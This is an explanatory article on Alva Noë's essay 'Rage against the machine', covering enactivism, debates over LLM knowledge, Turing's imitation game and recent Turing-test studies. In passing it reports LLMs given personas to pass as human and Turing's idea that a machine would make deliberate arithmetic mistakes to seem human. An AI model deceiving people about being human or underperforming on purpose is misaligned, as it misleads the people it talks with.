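# Alva Noë's essay "Rage against the machine" and its argument that computers cannot think

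## What does the essay claim, and what background does it assume?

*Rage against the machine* is an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) by the American philosopher Alva Noë. The online magazine Aeon published it in late October 2024, with the web page title "Can computers think? No. They can't actually do anything". Noë argues against the belief that AI systems understand, think or feel, or one day will. He holds that they do none of these things, and that the belief rests on too simple an idea of what people do when they think.

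The essay is about 3,000 words long and was out by 27 October 2024, the date of Choe Lab's *Can computers think?*, a post on the website of a brain research group. Noë begins by denying that computers do anything and by comparing them with older tools. He then blames talk of machine minds on too simple a picture of mental life, which he traces to the mathematician Alan Turing, and he spends the longest part of the essay on the test that Turing proposed in 1950. Next he discusses games, the piano and everyday talk, where he says people struggle against the rules they follow. He turns to large language models only in the last paragraphs.

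A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further, with human examples and feedback, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Noë names LLMs only twice in the essay, and he means his argument to cover every computer.

### Noë and enactivism

Noë was born in 1964, studied at Columbia, Oxford and Harvard, and has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2003. In 2024 he chaired its philosophy department and held a visiting fellowship at the Free University in Berlin, according to the notes to *Life after Life*, an episode of the podcast Love and Philosophy. His early reputation came from work on perception, especially the book *Action in Perception* (2004). The festival HowTheLightGetsIn summarizes his position as the view that perception is an activity,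 not a process in the brain.

Noë treats seeing as a skill, closer to riding a bicycle than to receiving a picture. When someone looks at a tomato on a table, only its near side faces her, yet it looks like a solid, round thing with a back. One kind of explanation is that the brain works out a three-dimensional model from the flat image on the retina. Noë's explanation is that she has a practical grasp of how the tomato's look would change if she leaned to the left, walked round the table, or picked it up and turned it over, and that these expectations let her see it as solid. The philosopher Andy Clark has objected that much visual processing happens in brain pathways that identify and locate objects, and that this processing is not an action in any ordinary sense.

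The essay depends on enactivism, the wider view to which Noë's account belongs, but not on who is right about the tomato. Enactivism holds that mind is something a living being does in dealing with its surroundings, not a process of computing inside the head. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in this sense in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The version that Varela and Thompson developed starts with the organism that keeps itself alive, whereas Noë starts with skilled movement. A bacterium, for example, takes in food and rebuilds its own parts. Because it can fail at this and die, some things around it are good for it and others bad, and its surroundings matter to it as nothing matters to a stone. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called such self-production autopoiesis and concluded that every living system has some form of cognition.

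The version that stresses movement does not, on its own, obviously rule out thinking machines, since a robot with a camera and wheels might in principle master how its images change as it moves. But the version that starts from self-maintenance rules out any machine that does not have to keep itself going. Noë is known for the first version, but he relies mostly on the second when he writes about computers.

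### Tools and the people who use them

Noë claims that computers cannot think and that they "don't even compute". He rejects the familiar view that machines calculate and people think, though his opening claim is easy to read that way. The education scholar David Labaree, who reprinted the essay on his blog in November 2024 as *Computers Can't Think*, introduces it by saying that computers are far better than people at algorithmic work, but that thinking is something else.

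Noë supports his claim by comparing computers with older tools. Any intelligence involved in using a pencil, a map or a calculator belongs, he says, to the people who use it and the people who invented it, and the same is true of digital tools. When someone keys 7 × 8 into a calculator and reads off 56, voltages change inside the case. Those changes amount to a multiplication because engineers arranged for certain states to stand for certain numbers and because someone wanted the product. On Noë's view, the person multiplied, using the calculator to do it. He seems to use "doing" to mean acting, which requires someone who cares about what happens. Things happen inside a calculator, as they do in a river when it cuts a valley, but neither is doing anything in this sense.

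Noë grants that people invent, make things and solve problems with computers, and that AI has "transformative promise and dangers" and is changing work in the arts, the sciences, industry and warfare. He also grants that tools change their users. Every tool brings a habit with it, as walking makes a path that later walkers follow, so our inventions can seem to govern us. He thinks this partly explains why people are tempted to find a mind in AI, which is fast, hard to understand and apparently out of control. But tools have influenced people since prehistory, and that influence is not evidence that a tool has a mind.

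No test of performance can refute this kind of claim. If a person using a calculator is the one doing the multiplying, that remains true when the calculator works a million times faster. But this also means that Noë can't base his case on what machines fail to do. He needs a separate account of what it takes to act, and at this point in the essay he only compares LLMs to pencils. Many of his readers did not accept that the two are similar enough for the comparison to hold. His earlier writing contains more of the reasoning.

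Noë had made the same claim ten years earlier about Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence*, a 2014 piece for a blog of the American broadcaster NPR, he compared Watson to a clock. A clock keeps time but does not know what time it is, and strictly speaking, people tell the time, using clocks. In the same way, he wrote, Watson did not answer questions or compete. People played *Jeopardy!* with it, and "all the doing was on our side."

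Noë also briefly described what machines lack. He wrote that an amoeba shows more intelligence, autonomy and originality than the most powerful computer. In his account, the amoeba seeks food, makes itself, and turns the medium it floats in into an environment where some things have value for it. It also gathers information. People use computers to process information, but the computers themselves have none. He added that he would start worrying about superintelligent machines when IBM built one with the agency and awareness of an amoeba.

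This is almost purely the enactivism of Varela and Thompson. In the argument, "intelligence" means having a stake in how things go, rather than skill at solving problems. An amoeba has such a stake, though it solves few problems and Noë allows that single-celled organisms are "not very bright". A reader who uses the word to mean problem-solving can agree with everything Noë says about the amoeba and still call Watson intelligent, so some of the disagreement over the essay is about what the word means. Noë's denial that Watson *did* anything is harder to settle by definition, because it depends on whether action requires the kind of stake an amoeba has. Noë returned to the subject for NPR in 2017, in *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, where he again called computers our tools.

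### The dispute over what LLMs know

By 2024 the machines could hold a conversation, and the case for crediting them with knowledge was stronger than it had been for Watson. Yale psychologist Ilker Yildirim and Yale philosopher L.A. Paul made that case carefully in *From task structures to world models* (2023). They separate two kinds of knowledge. A system has "instrumental knowledge" if it performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, giving answers that are mostly true and relevant. "Worldly knowledge" is the ordinary human kind, and it draws on a world model, an inner representation that preserves the causal structure of real things, such as how objects fall or what other people want.

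Yildirim and Paul grant LLMs the first kind. They think a program must pick up what task a text belongs to in order to predict it well. After "In summary", for example, a good predictor will adjust its guesses to fit a summary. Such knowledge may involve very little grasp of the physical world. A program might translate between two languages by matching phrases in one to phrases in the other, without knowing anything about what the phrases describe.

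They leave open how much worldly knowledge comes along with it, and one of their examples shows why. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it gave the wrong answer in eight of ten trials. A change of nouns would not confuse a person who understands why a box slides off a ball. The model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, which works for common wordings and fails for rarer ones.

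Yildirim and Paul contrast this with an experiment by Li and colleagues on the board game Othello. Li's team trained a small language model on more than a million sequences of moves from randomly played games, and never showed it a board. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could also read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predictions changed to match the new position. By learning to predict the next token, the model had recovered something of the process that produced the data. Yildirim and Paul call extending this result to ordinary language models "a leap of faith", and they list reasons for caution. Othello is a tiny domain, and the training games covered it densely. Its squares and pieces can each have a token, which is not true of most of the world. A full world model may also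 take too much computation to be worth building when a rough one is enough. They expect LLMs in most realistic settings to have instrumental knowledge that includes only limited worldly knowledge.

In 2024 Goddu, Noë and Thompson answered them in *LLMs don't know anything*, a two-page letter to the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that rejects even the modest version. Mariel Goddu works on how children learn about causes, and Thompson co-wrote *The Embodied Mind*, so the letter brings the two strands of enactivism together. It classes LLMs with maps and abacuses, as models that people make and use in order to know things. A map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, but they are not ignorant either.

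The rest of the letter is about causes. Suppose someone sees coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. She can soon predict that green will follow red, but she may not know that a traffic light outside the window produces the sequence, or what would make it stop. Knowing this means knowing what makes a difference to what, and Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can provide that knowledge. They add that "instrumental knowledge" is the wrong name for skill at prediction, since psychologists use the term for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions.

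Goddu and colleagues then turn the phrase "leap of faith" against those who used it, and count three leaps they consider absurd. The first is to suppose that a model of something could become the thing it models, so that a program built to look like a writer would be a writer. The second is to suppose that detecting statistical patterns and producing tokens could be a way to acquire causal knowledge. The third is to treat an LLM as an agent. They write that LLMs perform our tasks and none of their own, then say it would be better to say that LLMs "do not really do anything at all".

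The traffic-light example is a good objection to a predictor whose only data are the flashes. But text contains many reports of what people did and what happened as a result, including reports of power cuts that put traffic lights out, so a program that learns to predict such reports has at least second-hand evidence about causes. Goddu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people get their idea of cause from goal-directed action, their own and other people's. This is evidence about how children acquire the idea, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to acquire it.

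They also don't discuss the Othello experiment, which is the best evidence against their view. In their own example, the model seems comparable to a viewer who has worked out from the flashes alone that there is a traffic light and which lamp is lit. They could reply that a good map also preserves the structure of the country it shows, and anyone can read that structure off it, yet the map knows nothing. But this reply works only if an LLM, like a map, is not an agent. The letter's case therefore depends on the last of the three leaps, which has the least support. They say only that LLMs are tools built to serve human interests, and cite a paper by Roli and colleagues on how organisms come to know the world.

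Paul kept her position. On 5 October 2024, in *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists in Chicago, she suggested that an LLM can be thought of as realising a certain type of mind, with a certain type of knowledge. Noë's essay came out about three weeks later. Its first sentence, "Computers don't actually do anything", extends the letter's closing thought from LLMs to all computers. Noë leaves out the argument about causes and instead describes human beings in action as creatures who are always being disturbed by something and who push back.

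## Does the essay show that Turing replaced thinking with something thinner?

Noë thinks scientists have lost sight of these easily disturbed creatures, and he blames a "surreptitious substitution" that began with Turing. The phrase comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), who applied it to Galileo in *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). A carpenter planes a board until its edge is straight enough for the job. Geometry deals in perfectly straight lines, which nobody has ever seen, and Galileo's physics uses them to describe nature. Husserl accepted this method but objected that people forgot where the perfect lines came from, took the mathematical world for the real one, and treated the world of carpenters and boards as mere appearance.

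This kind of substitution requires that something thin replace something rich and that people no longer notice the difference. Noë finds four such substitutions in Turing's work. Turing did narrow the question each time, but he usually said he was doing it and explained why, which makes it hard to defend calling the substitutions "surreptitious."

### Computation and the Turing machine

In a 1936 paper on computable numbers, Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite table fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Mathematicians already had an informal idea of solving a problem mechanically, by following a recipe such as long division. Turing proposed that a problem can be solved this way exactly when one of his machines can solve it.

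Noë is right that mathematics alone can't decide whether this proposal is correct, because one side of the comparison is informal. In the 1936 paper, Turing argued for the proposal at some length, starting from what a person can do with pencil and paper, and he admitted that such arguments must in the end appeal to intuition. Noë is therefore wrong to say that Turing left the matter to the philosophers. He presumes that Turing thought it too meaningless to discuss, but Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used the words "too meaningless to deserve discussion" about the question whether machines can think.

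Turing also did not take calculation as his model of thought. In the 1950 paper he describes a human computer, a person who calculates by fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. Near the end he writes that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the complete discipline of calculation, though only slightly.

### The Imitation Game

The game that Turing put in place of "Can machines think?" has three players. An interrogator sits in one room, and a man and a woman sit in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, sends them questions, and must decide which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, for instance by claiming to have nine-inch hair. The woman tries to help, and her best policy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can also type that he is the woman. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator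 will go wrong as often as before.

Noë reports all this accurately, including that the interrogator is trying to tell a man from a woman, which many retellings omit. In the more familiar version, which appears in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, the interrogator has to work out which player is the computer. Turing was not consistent about this. Later in the paper he asks whether a digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play A's part satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". With no woman in the game, either both players pretend to be women or the interrogator has to tell a man from a machine. Turing doesn't say which, but he assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would, which suits the familiar version better. Noë omits this restatement, but that does his argument little harm, since in both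 versions Turing replaces the question about thinking with one about the interrogator's errors.

Noë also leaves out what Turing said about the replacement itself, which matters more. Turing wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because people would disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate, and he answered nine objections at length. He also considered that a machine might do something that should be called thinking, but lose the game because its thinking is so unlike a human's. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine plays well. So Turing accepted that a thinking machine could fail the game, which he could not have done if the game were his definition of thinking.

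Noë does credit Turing with one philosophical insight. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would mean you could know that a man thinks only by being him. Instead of arguing about this, he said, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Noë agrees that none of us has ever proved that the people around us have minds. On his reading, Turing set out to bring machines into our lives until we stopped asking whether they think or the answer became obvious, rather than to prove that they do.

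Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which supports this reading. Yet he also believed that evidence could sway a doubter. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and he expected Jefferson to be impressed if the replies stayed good. Noë also faces a problem here. If we credit one another with minds without proof, he needs a reason other than the absence of proof for not crediting machines with them.

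Machines now do well at the familiar version of the game. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first posted in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with one person and one program for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. In some games the researchers gave the language model a persona, instructing it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They analysed 1,023 games, and later ran 396 more that lasted fifteen minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows how often interrogators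 picked the program as the human.

| Program | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time, far worse than guessing. Even without the persona, they were right only 64% of the time.

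None of this proves that GPT-4.5 has a mind. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a program seems rather than directly testing intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones called the test "a game about lying" for the models. For Noë, GPT-4.5 is a tool like any other, whatever its score. Turing wouldn't claim that the result proves it has a mind either. He offered the game in place of the question about thinking, and held that people do without such proof even about each other.

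### Typed text and speech

Noë's complaint about typing depends on the idea of a formal system, which is a finite set of symbols and rules, both specified only by physical form rather than meaning. A Turing machine is a formal system, so it can take part in a conversation only if it receives the conversation in such symbols. Typed text meets this condition, but Noë argues that speech does not, because it is "breathy, hot movement" between people who have needs and projects, and is closer to dancing than to text-messaging. Turing said he wanted typed answers so that tones of voice would not help the interrogator. Noë calls this a sleight of hand, because only the typing makes it seem possible for a machine to join in.

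But Turing gave a fuller reason on the next page, which Noë doesn't quote. He thought the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. An enactivist should challenge this passage directly. If thinking is something a living body does in its surroundings, there may be no such line to draw, and Turing has assumed what is in dispute. That would be a serious fault in his argument, although he stated the assumption openly.

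Noë also says that typing hides what the philosopher Ned Block called the problem of inputs and outputs. Block raised it against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block pointed out that functionalists must describe the inputs and outputs in physical, or at least nonmental, terms, or they would be explaining the mind by means of the mind. If they describe the outputs as movements of arms and legs, their theory implies that an intelligent creature without limbs can't be in pain. If they describe them abstractly, as output one and output two, far too many systems count as having mental states. As an example, Block imagined someone arranging the economy of Bolivia so that its flows of money had the same pattern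 as a person's mental states.

Typing avoids this difficulty because people and machines can both produce text. But the difficulty is a problem for theories of what mental states are, and Turing didn't offer one. He needed only a way of communicating that both players could use.

Moshi, a voice system that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is a good test case for the claim that speech can't be formally specified. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) lists it as the first open-source dialogue system built on a spoken language model to take in speech and answer in speech in real time. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) explain in *Moshi* how the system turns sound into symbols. A recording starts as 24,000 numbers a second, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. An encoder shortens this sequence by a factor of 1,920, to 12.5 frames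 a second, each covering 80 milliseconds. It then describes every frame with eight codes, each picked from a list of 2,048. One code mainly tracks the linguistic content, and the other seven add detail about the sound. This produces 100 tokens a second, compared with three or four for the same speech written out.

When someone takes eight-tenths of a second to say "Really?", Moshi receives ten frames, or eighty codes. A bored "really" and an astonished one are spelled the same but differ in pitch and timing, so their codes differ too. The encoder chooses the codes from a finite alphabet, using only the physical properties of the sound. Noë said nobody could do this with speech.

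Défossez and colleagues agree with Noë about what typing leaves out. They built Moshi partly because systems that first convert speech to text lose emotion, accent and background sounds, and can't handle two people talking at once, which accounts for 10 to 20% of spoken time. Moshi processes its own voice and the user's as separate streams, so they can overlap. But it still predicts the words of its reply as text tokens before it predicts the matching sound. Its makers call this method "Inner Monologue" and found that it greatly improves what Moshi says. In September 2026, *RetroThinker* (2026) described Moshi's coding, which uses eight codes every 80 milliseconds, as background to a method for "retrospective thinking" in speech models.

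For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. Listeners took the machine for a person 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real people as people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems came close to human level in coherence and in remembering earlier parts of the conversation. They were recognisable as machines by their mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress, lack of "ums" and breaths, flat emotion and tendency to agree too readily. The test also favoured the systems, because Li and colleagues left out many human conversations with interruptions, which many of the systems could not imitate.

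They had collected these judgments by September 2025, so the figures don't cover newer voices. The design also differs from Jones and Bergen's because the listeners heard recordings and asked no questions. Still, the contrast with 73% in typed chat supports Noë's suspicion that a keyboard hides much of what people do when they talk. It doesn't support his claim that speech is beyond formal specification. Scripted dialogues read by text-to-speech programs fooled listeners more often than most of the nine systems did, and those voices were also made of codes.

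Noë has a reply. The eighty codes for "Really?" record a sound, but an utterance is something that someone does to someone else, such as doubting a friend's story, and no list of codes amounts to that. This seems right, but it is just as true of a typed "Really?" Text and speech can both be formally specified as physical marks or sounds, but not as things that people do to one another. So the switch from speech to typing can't make the difference that Noë says it makes. His case then depends on the claim that a computer isn't anyone, and for that he relies on the comparison with tools.

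### Games and rules

The last replacement is "the tacit substitution of games for meaningful human exchange". Noë calls the gamification of life one of Turing's most troubling legacies. A game a computer can handle has fixed rules, settled values, and clear winners and losers. Noë says real games also test the people who play them, which is why a child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves.

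The Imitation Game has a clear result but hardly any rules about what the players may say. Turing chose questions and answers because they could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. (The answer to the sum, which comes after a pause of about thirty seconds, is wrong by a hundred. Turing says later that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.)

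Turing didn't think that people live by a rulebook either. One of the objections he considered starts from the fact that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. Turing agreed, but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can knowingly follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules and still be subject to such laws. So Noë's complaint that AI researchers treat speaking as the straightforward application of rules doesn't apply to Turing. It may apply to some of his successors, but Noë names none of them.

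Turing proposed building a good player by making a simple "child machine" and educating it. Some of its rules would change as it learned, its teacher often wouldn't know what was going on inside it, and it would make mistakes. He thought its education could begin with an abstract activity like chess. Alternatively, it could be given the best sense organs money could buy and taught to understand and speak English, with a teacher pointing at things and naming them as for a child. He didn't know which approach was right and wanted people to try both. The second is very different from a closed game played through a keyboard.

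Turing also had an answer for people who list things machines will never do, such as fall in love, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought they were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were built for narrow purposes and had very little storage. The same answer applies to Noë's remark that computers "make no new games", insofar as Noë bases it on what computers have done so far. Noë's deeper reason is that computers have no concerns of their own, and Turing does say little about that. He described training machines by reward and punishment, and noted that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He thought a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He allowed that the lack of such enjoyment would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends, but he didn't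 consider whether a machine that enjoyed nothing would have any reason to think.

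## Why does Noë say that thinking requires resistance?

Noë thinks a creature with no concerns would have no reason to think, and that everything people care about comes from irritation and disorientation. With people, he says, there is always "a pebble in the shoe". A real pebble makes a walker notice a foot she had been ignoring, change her step, and perhaps stop to take the shoe off. Noë believes that without such disturbances there would be no language, games, goals or consciousness.

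Noë also argues that people resist the rules, tools and traditions they use, and that this resistance is part of thinking. Being disturbed differs from resisting, since a person can be bothered by a pebble and do nothing about it, but Noë moves quickly from one to the other.

### Jonas on the needs of living things

The idea of disturbance comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom irritability "is the germ, and as it were the atom, of having a world". Biologists use "irritability" for an organism's ability to respond to a stimulus, as an amoeba does when it draws back from a needle. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that even this simple response involves a self with something to lose.

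Jonas's reasoning, as Ezequiel Di Paolo explains it in his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, starts from metabolism, much as Varela and Thompson's enactivism later did. An organism stays the same organism while constantly replacing its matter. It doesn't depend on any particular particles, but it always needs new ones, and this need gives it an interest in what happens. *The body social* quotes Jonas's description of an organism's existence as "its own function, its own concern, its own continuous achievement".

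Animals have to cross a distance to reach their food, so they need to perceive and move. They also have to wait for it, so they feel desire, and fear what might happen before they get it. Human beings also form images of themselves. A person can compare her life with the one she wanted and be unhappy about the difference. This is the closest Jonas comes to Noë's idea that people criticise what they do.

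Jonas thought a machine that seeks a goal is still far from having values, because its purposes come from someone else and whether it achieves them doesn't change what it is. A thermostat that fails to warm the room is still a thermostat. Metabolism explains why staying alive matters to an organism, but Di Paolo points out that animals also care about sex and about their young, and that Jonas doesn't show that all such values derive from metabolism. Di Paolo leaves open whether new values can arise in some other way. If they can, a machine that doesn't metabolise might have some too.

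Jonas also could not object to thinking machines just because they are made of matter. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he argued that anyone who rejects dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate things, must accept that matter produced life, the senses and human consciousness. So when Noë calls computers "dumb matter put to work by us", he needs to explain what is wrong with how that matter is organised.

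### Chess, the piano and talk

Noë's longer examples concern the relation between doing something and thinking about how one does it. Playing chess, speaking and playing the piano are first-order activities. Second-order reflection means questioning, criticising or correcting what one is doing, or the rules one is following. Noë says this reflection is part of the activity from the start, not an optional extra, because each keeps changing the other. He calls this connection entanglement.

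Noë denies that the child's nausea at the chess tournament is a mere side effect of the game. While she looks for a move, she is also judging how well she is doing and imagining how she will look if she loses. Her playing therefore includes some reflection, though the example shows more clearly that she cares. Many people play chess calmly, which is presumably why Noë says only that nausea must be a real possibility in a human game.

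A piano's design limits what a player can do. It has no note between C and C sharp, for instance, and a beginner has to fit her posture, hands and feet to it. If she could do so completely, she would be a player piano, which plays itself from a paper roll. But people can't, and they find the instrument hard. Noë says that to master the piano is "to push back, to say no". He thinks musicians make music out of the difficulty by struggling with the keyboard and the tradition behind it. They slap the piano, bang on it and shout.

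Fluent players may not recognise themselves in this account. As *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* notes, phenomenologists have observed that a practised musician plays without explicit awareness of what her body is doing. But in an earlier work, *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) describes perceiving as a habitual activity and says that habits belong to a person even when she isn't controlling them. She can also become aware of them, unlike the firing of her neurons. So the pianist need not reflect while she plays, as long as she could notice a habit, dislike it and work on it. Noë makes the same qualification in the essay when he writes that human activity is "always (at least potentially) the site of conflict". This claim is weaker than his later statement that "we always resist", but more plausible.

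Noë's best example is conversation. If one person says "See you next Friday" and the other asks "This Friday or the one after?", they are using talk to examine their own words. Such questions are an ordinary part of conversation, so talking would not be the same without them. They also change the language over time, as people replace phrases that cause trouble. He concludes that speakers who never struggled with words would have at most "the shell or semblance of human life with language", and that to imagine such speakers is to imagine the language of machines like LLMs.

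### From *Strange Tools* to *The Entanglement*

Noë first worked out this relation between doing and reflecting in his philosophy of art. People everywhere sing and dance, but only some of their singing and dancing is art, and his book *Strange Tools* (2015) addresses the puzzle of what makes the difference. Mohan Matthen illustrates the puzzle in his review of the book. If the tenor Luciano Pavarotti hummed while he brushed his teeth, his humming wasn't art, but it is hard to say what was missing.

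Noë distinguishes two levels of activity. Breastfeeding, driving and talking with a friend are "organised activities", which Diatrope's review of *Strange Tools* describes as basic and involuntary. Art and philosophy reshape these activities. For example, people dance at weddings, and a choreographer puts dancing on a stage, where an audience can look at it and wonder what dancing is. Flavorwire's *Art Is a Tool for Reorganizing Our Lives*, an interview about the book, describes both art and philosophy as being about how people are organised and how they might reorganise themselves. Reorganisation is the change that art and philosophy produce in a person or a practice.

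*The Entanglement* (2023) brings the levels closer together. Luka Zurkic's *The Entanglement by Alva Noë* reports the book's claim that art and philosophy are not optional additions to ordinary life, because artistic and reflective activities become part of everyday ones. For example, someone who dances at a wedding today has seen films and music videos, and these have changed how she dances, so even her unreflective dancing has some choreography in it.

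The essay goes further than Noë's 2015 book *Strange Tools*, in which, according to Publishers Weekly's review, we "lose ourselves in the flow" of organised activities. In the 2024 essay, Noë writes that "flow eludes us" and that we have striving, argument and negotiation instead. This change matters for his case against machines. If ordinary talk could flow by itself and art and philosophy came afterwards, a machine might be able to talk and lack only the art and philosophy. Noë avoids this conclusion by treating criticism as part of talk from the beginning.

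### Learning and being trained

Noë agrees with the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood that no painter invents painting, and no musician invents the musical culture she finds herself in. Noë says that people are always to some degree "recyclers and samplers". An LLM also recombines what others have made, so one might conclude that people and LLMs learn in much the same way.

Noë replies that people have experience, rather than being "trained up" on data. A child who learns to say "please" learns more than which word tends to follow "Can I have a biscuit". She finds out that it gets her biscuits, that it works better in some tones of voice than others, and that she can annoy her parents by refusing to say it. For Noë, learning a language is learning to work, flirt, pray, negotiate and pretend, and learners never simply absorb what others teach them.

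The contrast fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well when the model is later trained by attempting tasks and getting rewards that depend on the results, because its own attempts then affect what it learns. Noë could still say that the developers decide what counts as success. A child's parents also decide this at first, but the child may later reject their standards. Noë seems to have this in mind when he calls human values "always problematic".

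### The argument in steps

Noë doesn't set out his argument formally. A numbered version might run like this:

1. Human beings act because things disturb them and so matter to them.
2. Human beings also question, resist and change what they do, and nobody can separate the doing from this resistance.
3. Human thinking is something human beings do, so it involves disturbance and resistance.
4. Anything that thinks must involve disturbance and resistance.
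5. Nothing disturbs a computer, and a computer resists nothing.
6. Therefore computers do not think.

The examples support the first three steps but not the fourth, which extends the argument from human life to thinking in general. That step appears in the essay's subtitle, "To think is to resist", but Noë never defends it separately.

Noë's best defence would be that the skill of talking is entangled with people's struggles with talk. If people have no skill of talking apart from those struggles, then there is no such skill for a machine to have, and the machine must be doing something else. But two things that are inseparable in people can be separate elsewhere. A person can't walk without keeping her balance, while a cart, though it doesn't walk, can cover the same ground with no sense of balance. Similarly, someone who says that LLMs think may mean only that they produce the results that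 people produce by thinking.

Philosophers have since argued about a similar step. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from rationality that LLMs don't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails and leaves open whether LLMs think purely by association, as a person does when "salt" makes her think of pepper. They claim only that if LLMs think, they probably think this way. Going from salt to pepper takes no criticism or struggle, but most people would still call it a thought. Noë would have to deny that it is one, or say that it counts as thinking only because it happens in a life full of struggle.

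### What "resistance" might mean

How plausible the fourth and fifth steps are depends on what "resistance" means, and Noë's examples suggest more than one meaning.

Resistance may mean reflecting on what one is doing. The questions people ask about each other's words fit this meaning best, and the chess player's worry about her own play fits it to some extent. But not all thinking can require such reflection, because Noë credits animals with thought. In 2021 he wrote about how meat shows up in an animal's "thought and experience", and said that animals without language can find out where the nuts are hidden. A squirrel presumably doesn't ask whether it is looking for nuts in the right way. This meaning also doesn't clearly exclude machines, since an LLM can criticise and rewrite its own draft. Noë would say that the LLM isn't really reflecting, but he would need a further reason, such as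 that it doesn't care whether the draft is any good.

Resistance may also mean changing the practice itself. The piano example supports this meaning, because musicians who banged on the instrument added to what piano music could be. So do the examples of talk and of Collingwood's painter, who joins a tradition and may alter it. But this is too strict a requirement for thinking, because most piano pupils don't change piano music, and they are certainly thinking.

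Resistance may instead mean having something at stake. The examples of the pebble and the nauseated child support this reading, and Jonas's organisms have the simplest kind of stake. Noë's conclusion needs this meaning, because squirrels and piano pupils meet the requirement while a computer might fail it however well it performed. But having a stake is hardly resistance in the ordinary sense, since an amoeba has a stake in finding food without rebelling against anything. The case against machines therefore depends on the enactivist idea that only living things have anything at stake. Noë's account of music and conversation is the more original part of the essay and describes human thinking well, but it adds little to that case.

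### Do enactivists have to agree?

*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes at least four versions of enactivism. Noë holds the sensorimotor version, which he and Kevin O'Regan developed in a 2001 paper. That version has led O'Regan to think, contrary to Noë, that engineers could build a conscious robot. Raúl Arrabales and O'Regan (2010) set out O'Regan's argument in *How to Make a Robot that Feels*.

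O'Regan holds that a person has the feel of red when she attends to the fact that she is dealing skilfully with something that changes light in the way red surfaces do. On his view, the brain does not produce the redness. He cites experiments in which vibrations on the skin came to feel like seeing because they changed with the observer's movements, as visual input would. He says sensations seem more real than thoughts because they change when the body moves and because sudden changes in them interrupt thinking. To be conscious of a sensation, a person also needs a self with access to the fact that she is exercising the skill. O'Regan believes that AI and robotics can supply both the self and this access by computation, so a robot that had them should be conscious.

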